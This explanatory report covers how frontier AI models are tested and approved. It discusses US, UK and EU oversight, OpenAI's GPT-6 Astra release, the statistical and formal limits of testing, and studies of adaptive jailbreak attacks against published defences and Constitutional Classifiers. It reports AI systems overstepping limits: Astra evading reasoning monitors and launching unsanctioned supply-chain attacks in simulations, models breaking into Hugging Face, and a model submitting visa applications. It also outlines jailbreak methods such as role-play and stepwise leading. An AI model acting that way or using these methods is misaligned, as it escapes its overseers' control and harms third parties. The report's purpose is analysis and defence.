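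The Federation's own proposal would leave the tests classified. Federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and MIT, would assess the evaluation standards as third parties. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation admits that this would take extra time and resources, but outside assessment is useful even if the public never sees the benchmark. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, because the order contains none.

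### Government testing in the US and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

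CAISI mainly looks for capabilities that matter to national security, and developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The agreements also cover assessment after release, which EO 14409 does not. This could matter a lot because new tools and prompting methods can make the same model more capable months later. However, CAISI did not announce a schedule for these later tests or an event that would trigger one. Its findings go to the developer and the government, and may lead to voluntary improvements. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for the public to see test results.

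Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work and has usually tested important models before release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it, saying that the companies are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company had replied to Kelly's questions when the article appeared.

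If the report is right, the British testers may have kept some access, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. But they would have lost the time before launch, when a developer can still fix a problem without withdrawing the product. Without the developer's help, they would also have been unable to test versions with safeguards removed. Customers would have lost information, because the institute publishes some of its results, while the US review that had to come first is secret. Each body's work is also a useful check on the other's, at least when both get the model early enough.

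### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Government testers can advise, but developers decide under their own rules whether to release a model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards are needed, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

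In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time to a model it planned to release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

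Models can be dangerous even during development. In July, other OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test (a later section describes the incident). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited that incident and Astra's test results as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

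On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in a post called *Path to Astra*. Astra had built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page, despite the isolation meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the machine. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control. These results demonstrate Astra's capability. OpenAI then said its safeguards had to prevent criminals from using Astra to attack well-defended targets and Astra from taking unauthorized actions on its own. Whether the safeguards prevent criminal use depends on how well they resist misuse, which OpenAI was assessing itself.

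A Critical designation still allowed OpenAI to share the model with others. The company restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group and prepared a more limited version for general use. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might block legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task started by another company's software would stop. Customers will presumably complain, and if OpenAI relaxes the safeguards in response, the model may become easier to misuse than it was at launch, even though its weights have not changed.

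The rollout began on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's safety overview, published at launch, reported a weakness in one of the main ways of supervising the model. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI uses automatic monitors to check this text for signs of trouble. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI pointed out that this evidence came largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

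On 9 September OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which it reports the model's test results, to state that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring, and signs that the model can recognize a test. The statement fairly describes what the tests established, but OpenAI added it six days after the release.

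On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own finding that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target installs from someone else.

This finding concerns what the model does without permission, so it is not purely about capability or resistance. It does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor overall, since a model can behave better on average and worse in one kind of task. Simulations alone also cannot establish how often Astra would do this when customers use it. Still, the public did not learn of the result until 25 days after the release began.

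### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of protection:

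1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor.

An auditor under the Accord would therefore examine a company's procedures. A good audit might establish that the company monitors its models and responds to alarms, but not that a particular model resists prompt injection. In this respect the Accord is more like the certificate for a carmaker's management system than a product certificate, except that no authority can withdraw anything if the audit goes badly.

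The administration's new AI task force issued its first instruction within two weeks, telling companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force acted because an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman.

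The Accord had no timetable until officials and the companies agreed on dates on 3 December (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), published on 4 December, quoted a description of the Accord as nonbinding.

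Oddly, a company can hire its auditor a month before any minimum standards exist to audit against, and the companies themselves are to meet regularly to establish standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because each developer picks and pays its own auditor. A later section covers how such audits should work.

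### What the law requires after release

In the US, the binding duties come from the states. Crowell & Moring describes a series of state laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety audits, so a developer there cannot avoid an audit by leaving a voluntary agreement.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The short deadline should help officials learn of failures while customers can still protect themselves. But developers can only report incidents they recognize, and they may never find out that a model followed an instruction hidden in a customer's document.

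A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices. New California laws signed in autumn 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. This addresses part of Desai's question, because someone other than the developer would judge whether an auditor is competent. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require internal risk management and independent evaluation nationally, but it was still a bill as of October 2026. By then, the Accord's signatories had agreed only that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law "over time".

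The EU has the strongest powers over a model that is already in use. Its AI Act treats general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, separately from the high-risk systems described earlier. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others to this group.

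The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition. The developer must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act therefore covers both capability and resistance, but the developer runs the tests and does not need anyone's approval before release.

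A voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance comes closest to a schedule for re-approval. Developers that signed the code's safety chapter must send the Commission a report on each model it covers at release. They generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that the original case for acceptable risk no longer holds. A new jailbreak could be such a reason even if the model has not changed, and most of the product schemes lack a trigger of this kind.

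The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

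If a developer hosts the only copy of a model, it can switch the model off for European customers the same day. If it has published the weights, it can remove them from its own site but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

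## Theory: what tests and proofs before release can establish

Nearly all the schemes described so far rely on testing to find flaws before release. Engineers and mathematicians working on aircraft controls, telephone exchanges and operating systems worked out most of the limits of such testing decades before language models existed.

### A run of tests without a failure

Suppose the bank's security team asks the loan assistant 3,000 questions meant to make it reveal another customer's income, and it never does. If the assistant failed on 1 question in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance even smaller. The team can therefore rule out failure rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.

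The 95% upper bound after n clean tests is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug researchers call this the rule of three. They use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

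The test result is compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. If the bank's officers ask 4,000 questions a day, that rate would mean an average of four leaks a day. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the team would need to run 3 million tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If the team made its 3,000 questions by putting different names into 60 templates, the questions may be worth little more than 60 tests, which support a bound of only 1 in 20. Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. A program that searches the assistant's replies for income figures would miss the disclosure in "she earns about twice what you do".

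### Why the bound lapses

The 3/n bound applies to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in actual use. This is hard to arrange even without attackers, since the same program can be much more reliable for one customer than for another.

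An attacker makes it nearly impossible to predict from random tests how often a system will fail after release. Suppose 1 phrasing in 10,000 gets an assistant to leak information. A team that tries 3,000 random phrasings has about a 74% chance of missing all the bad ones. If it then reports that at most 1 in 1,000 phrasings cause a leak, it will be correct. But that bound describes only how common the bad phrasings are, and an attacker who learns one of them can reuse it and succeed every time.

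The bound also no longer holds once the system changes, even if the change is a repair, because the clean tests were run on the earlier version. If question 2,500 causes a leak and the developers fix it, the fix may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. Strictly, the team has to restart its count of clean tests from zero.

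Attackers can also choose when to act. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a finite test alone cannot bound what a patient adversary does after a final approval.

### Testing and repair

Developers normally repair the bugs that testers find, so a program should become more reliable as testing goes on. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, worked out how fast this happens in a large program with many bugs.

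If bug i causes a failure in a fraction E_i of random tests, the chance that it survives t tests undetected is e^(−E_i t). For a single bug this chance falls quickly, so a bug that shows up in 1 test in 100 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 1,000 tests. But testing a large program removes the common bugs first and leaves the rare ones, which take longer to find. The failure rate from all the remaining bugs together therefore falls only as k/t, where k is a constant that depends on the program's initial quality and how much of it the testers cover.

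Halving a program's failure rate requires doubling its total testing time. If a program fails once in 1,000 hours after 1,000 hours of testing, the testers need another 9,000 hours to reach one failure in 10,000 hours, and 90,000 more to reach one in 100,000. Brady and colleagues argue that this is about the best anyone can expect, and that the result will usually be worse.

In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the total running time on test grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

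Brady and colleagues also derive what they call a version of Murphy's law, that testing removes only the minimum number of bugs needed for the program to pass the tests. A change in how people use the program may later trigger the bugs that remain. This would explain why, at software companies, a second team often quickly finds several important bugs in a program that the first team tested until it seemed very reliable. It also connects two of the ways an approval can fail, because a latent flaw may do no harm until the use of the system changes.

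The 1/t result assumes that a repair removes one bug and changes nothing else. When developers retrain a language model to refuse one jailbreak, its responses to many other inputs may change too, so 1/t is probably optimistic for language models.

### Very high reliability

For some systems even a very low failure rate is too high. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

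Littlewood and Strigini ask how much testing could justify such a claim. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and that the assessor starts with no opinion about that rate. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. An even chance of running for a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

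An assessor who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that prior trust. In one of their examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and there is time to test it for only a thousand. To conclude that the program meets this requirement, the assessor has to more or less believe it does before testing begins.

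That belief could come from the developer's record, but a good record is weaker evidence than it appears. If all n of a developer's earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor had no prior opinion of the developer's methods, the expected probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, this is 90%. Even that figure assumes the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

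A second layer of defence also helps less when it tends to miss the same attacks as the first. Suppose the bank installs two filters, each of which misses 1 attack in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would miss only 1 in a million. But suppose that 1% of attacks are difficult, that each filter independently misses a tenth of those, and that both catch everything else. Each filter still misses 1 attack in 1,000, but both now miss 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs that were difficult for one version tended to be difficult for the others.

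Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more tests in simulation, but there was still doubt about whether the simulation was realistic and recognized failures correctly. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability an assessor can claim, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. A simple protection system for a nuclear reactor may have a few lines of code and no operating system, so an assessor can learn much more about it than about an air traffic control network.

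### One attacker against a large testing team

All this concerns accidents. For attacks, the best-known version of the argument is in *Why Information Security is Hard*, which Anderson presented in December 2001. He imagines a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would show up once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can spend 1,000 hours a year looking for a bug. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

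According to Anderson, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, but the chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 10%. The figure for Paddy is right, because a million bugs that each appear once in a billion hours together produce one failure per 1,000 hours, and he can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing.

Anderson's figures for Brian are too high by a factor of ten. In 10 million hours, Brian has a 1% chance of finding any particular bug, so he finds about 10,000 of the million, and the chance that Paddy's is among them is 1%. He would need 100 million hours a year to reach the printed figures. With the corrected numbers, the chance that he has found Paddy's bug after ten years is still under 10%, though Anderson writes that he will have found it by then.

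The mistake overstates how well Brian does, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's conclusion that Paddy has the advantage. In the first year, Brian searches for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still has a 99% chance of missing the bug that Paddy found. Even if Brian repairs all 10,000 bugs he finds, Paddy's average search grows only from 1,000 hours to about 1,010.

The example depends heavily on all the bugs being equally rare. If Paddy had found a bug that appears once in a million hours, Brian would almost certainly have found it first. In a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson calls a system with a million very rare bugs an extreme case. But after long testing, the bugs that remain are mostly rare, so a well-tested product may be closer to his example than a new product is.

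The later paper also argues that secrecy helps when a company's own testers have better access to a product than attackers do. Suppose the testers have full access, while attackers get only a restricted version in which bugs are ten times harder to find. The attackers' rate of success then drops tenfold. If the testers had also worked with the restricted version, they would have removed fewer bugs, and the advantage would disappear. By the same reasoning, an AI developer has an advantage over attackers if it tests with access to the model's weights and sells access only over the internet. It loses that advantage if it publishes the weights.

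Anderson discusses three ways out of this problem. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so Paddy would need 100 times as many hours and have to recruit friends. Second, one repair may remove a whole class of bugs, as when a new compiler prevents a common type of memory error. Third, the designers can make the security-critical part so small that testers can find every bug in it. The bank did something like this when it gave the assistant a read-only database account. An administrator can check that account's permissions for every table in an afternoon, so a complete check was possible, although the bank's testers skipped a table.

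### A proof about an operating system

If a component is small enough, its developers may be able to prove that it works. Unlike 3,000 clean tests, a proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof is about a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. Bridge builders allow for such differences by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require. Software designers usually have no equivalent, because it is unclear what a "stronger" program would be.

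The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program may do). In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires. The proof rules out many common kinds of attack that rely on the code doing something its developers never intended. Later work proved that the kernel, if correctly configured, keeps one program's data from leaking to another.

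These proofs rest on assumptions about the processor. In the formal model, an instruction either runs or doesn't. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the data it fetched may still be in its cache, a small and fast memory. Another program can then time how long it takes to read various addresses. A fast read reveals what the processor fetched, and from this the program can work out a secret it has no permission to read.

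Researchers published attacks of this kind, called Spectre, in January 2018. The seL4 proof about information leaks remained valid, because it had explicitly excluded leaks through timing. But a customer who had read only that the kernel was "proved secure" would have believed that its programs could not read each other's secrets, when on many ordinary processors they might have been able to.

Timing attacks were outside the threat model. The processors had used this kind of speculative execution for years, so the weakness already existed when the developers finished the proof. Repeating the proof would not have revealed it, and someone had to question the formal model of the processor to find it.

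### A guarantee for learned models

Nobody can write a full specification for a learned model, so developers cannot prove it correct as the seL4 team did for its kernel. They can sometimes prove the narrower claim that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. One method is randomized smoothing, which researchers developed mainly for image classifiers.

Suppose a program has to say whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. Instead of asking once, the smoothed version makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, asks the program about all of them, and gives the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The answer is then guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the photograph smaller than

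R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

For example, let σ be 0.5, and suppose the program answers "cat" for 99% of the noisy copies and "dog" for 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the photograph has 100 by 100 grey pixels, an attacker could change every pixel by about 1% of the full range and the answer would still be "cat". The attacker could also turn one black pixel white, a change of size 1. Turning two black pixels white is a change of about 1.41, which the guarantee does not cover.

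The method works because a small change to the photograph only slightly shifts the range of noisy copies, so the program receives mostly the same pictures as before. In the worst case, a change of size d reduces the probability of "cat" from Φ(2.326) to Φ(2.326 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. When d reaches 1.16, the probability of "cat" falls to Φ(0), or 50%. The probability of "dog" could then also be 50%, which would be a tie.

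In practice the developer can't calculate pA exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. By the rule of three, if the model classifies all of about 300 copies as "cat", the developer can claim with 95% confidence that pA is at least 99%. The sampling is sound here because the developer chooses the noise at random and the attacker can't influence it.

The guarantee covers one photograph and one fixed version of the program. It does not establish that the answer is right, so a smoothed program may reliably call a fox a cat. It also does not cover changes that a person would hardly notice but alter many pixels, such as moving the whole picture slightly to the left.

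For the loan assistant, the biggest problem is deciding what counts as a small change. A developer could count changed words instead of changes in brightness, and prove that altering three words of a payslip makes no difference. But the applicant writes the payslip and could add a whole paragraph, which the proof would not cover.

### Whether a fixed set of guardrails can withstand every prompt

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) sets out to prove that no finite set of guardrails, his term for safeguards, can be completely robust. A journal published the paper in May 2026. The next month NIST, where Vassilev works, announced it as a proof that some prompt will always defeat an AI system's rules.

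The argument builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but most long strings of characters can't be printed by any program much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin proved that, beyond a certain length, no fixed system of proof can show that a particular string has no such shorter program.

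To see why, suppose a system could prove that no program of n bits or fewer prints the string x, for some very large n. Someone could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, and prints x. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus the space to write down n, which is 30 bits when n is a billion. So a program shorter than n bits would print x, which contradicts the proof.

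Vassilev applies this to harmful prompts. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen one by putting a harmless request in front of it. Some of them therefore can't be printed by any short program, and no checker can prove this about them once n is large enough. He concludes that any policy will let some adversarial prompts through.

This last step does not follow. The checker can't prove a statement about how long a program must be to print the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. By the paper's definitions, the prompt in the proof comes from the set that the policy blocks. The theorem also applies to a finite filter that refuses every prompt, yet no prompt gets past that filter.

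A second theorem in the paper covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. The number of prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle. Vassilev is right that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every possible prompt, but this is a practical limit that does not depend on Gödel's results.

The conclusion is probably still true of any useful assistant, and Vassilev's examples support it better than his theorems do. One example is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter that receives only this sentence must either refuse the student or help the thief, and adding more rules won't change that. He also describes attackers who hide a request in a role-play, draw a forbidden word with typed characters, or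 lead a model towards the forbidden answer step by step.

Even so, a successful attack can exist without being easy to find. Some string of characters will open any password-protected account, but an attacker who makes a million guesses a second would need about 100 million years to try every password of 12 random letters and digits. Vassilev acknowledges that his proof does not show attackers how to find a successful prompt. He recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when one succeeds, with the aim of making new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

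Jailbreaks are likely to be much easier to find than passwords. A wrong guess at a password reveals nothing about the right one, but an attacker can use a model's partial answer as a hint about what to try next. There may also be a great many successful prompts, whereas only one password is correct. The number matters because, in Anderson's model, the time an attack takes depends on how many flaws remain. Paddy needs only 1,000 hours to find a bug because there are a million of them, and he would need a billion hours if there were just one.

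The bank's security team therefore can't truthfully claim that no prompt will hijack the assistant. It could claim that five skilled testers who knew how the filter worked spent 400 hours each and found no way through. The bank can compare that effort with what the attackers in its threat model could put in. However, the effort required may fall sharply. NIST's announcement quotes Vassilev's warning that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same weakness elsewhere soon afterwards. If someone publishes a prompt that works on the bank's model, the next loan applicant can copy it without having to search for one.

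## Experiments: defences attacked again and systems changed after testing

Suppose five skilled testers each spend 400 hours on the bank's assistant and find no way through. The bank would want to know whether five more testers would find one, and whether the result still holds once the assistant changes. Researchers have run experiments on both questions. In some experiments, attackers study a defended system that stays the same. In others, researchers change the system and repeat the tests.

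### Twelve published defences

Developers usually test a new defence against a fixed list of known attacks, which gives little idea of what people will try once they have read how the defence works. Attacks designed with that knowledge are called adaptive attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

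The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Three of their methods were automatic. In these, a program proposes an attack, measures how close it came to succeeding, and uses the result to improve the next attempt. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants. They mainly measured the share of test cases in which the attacker got the forbidden answer or the unauthorized action.

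Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2%. When Nasr and colleagues ran a benchmark's ready-made attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%, but their own automatic attacks succeeded much more often.

| Approach | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
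| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Further training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Further training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
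| A hidden check that attackers are not supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% for an attacker who knows the design |

In the MELON result, keeping the design secret stopped about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That protection is useful, but it is weak support for an approval.

People still did better than the automatic search. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants in all of them. The contestants were credited with a scenario if any one of the hundreds of them succeeded, which is a fair way to count if attackers share what they find.

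These results are weaker evidence about ageing than they look. Nasr and colleagues relied on existing attack ideas, so many of the defences would probably have failed the same test on the day they were published. The weaknesses were mostly latent flaws that the original tests were too weak to reveal. The paper also doesn't establish what resources an attack requires. The researchers used a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all, and they concede that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers.

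### One defence through successive tests

Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters built by Anthropic, have a longer record. They are mainly meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, has a language model generate thousands of examples of each, and trains the filters on them. In the original design, one filter checks the user's message, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

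The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need answers to many questions and could not easily tell which answers were wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally would be of limited use.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first large test in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They invited 405 people to a closed bug bounty and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the guarded prototype also refused so many harmless questions that Anthropic could not have sold it.

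One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The filter had in fact detected the forbidden reply, but a bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the detection. A test of the filter alone would have missed this bug.

Anthropic then built a version that used less computing power and refused less. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, the success rate was 86% against the model alone and 4.4% with the filters, which required 23.7% more computing power. In February 2025 the company put a guarded model online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the work, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four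 participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

Attackers may have learned something between the two tests, but the results could have differed even if they hadn't. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success are compatible with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours, and the public took 3,700 hours to produce one. The two systems and the questions also differed. On the third day Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, so the later attempts may have been more serious.

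A year later, in February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute announced in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* what they believe is the first fully automated attack to defeat these filters. The attack took them months to develop, and they worked from accounts that were exempt from bans.

By then Anthropic had redesigned the system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that further testing of the older design had revealed two families of attack that disguise the request or the answer. Their main change was to have one filter check the question and answer together, since a coded answer is easier to recognize next to the question that set up the code. They then reduced the computation this required, in two steps, and ran a bounty on each version. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight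 questions, and a universal jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | One, after 100 hours |
| Cheap filter first, better filter for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None |
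| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

The last row represents 1,736 hours of work. The counts are small, so the apparent steady improvement is uncertain. If the final version had been no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious flaws in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. If it had been no better than the version before it, that chance would have been close to 50%. These estimates assume that the attempts were independent, which is generous. The final version is probably stronger than the 2025 design, but the bounty results are not enough to determine whether it is stronger than its immediate predecessor.

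"None" in the last column can also mislead. According to a footnote in the paper, expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Still, the defence improved while using much less computation, with the final version needing only 3.5% as much as the older one. Repeated attacks helped because the redesign addressed weaknesses that testers had found. A developer that stopped testing after the clean bounty would have been left with the older design and a misleadingly good result.

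### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, they have found one for every system they have tested, but the time needed has grown. For one leading system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made it answer requests about biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute does not name the two systems, so they may come from different companies.

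The improvement is also uneven. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reported that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies and his colleagues broke some companies' recent models in about 30 minutes, while others took about five hours. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break. An approval based on one impressive figure may therefore cover only the topic the developer worked hardest on.

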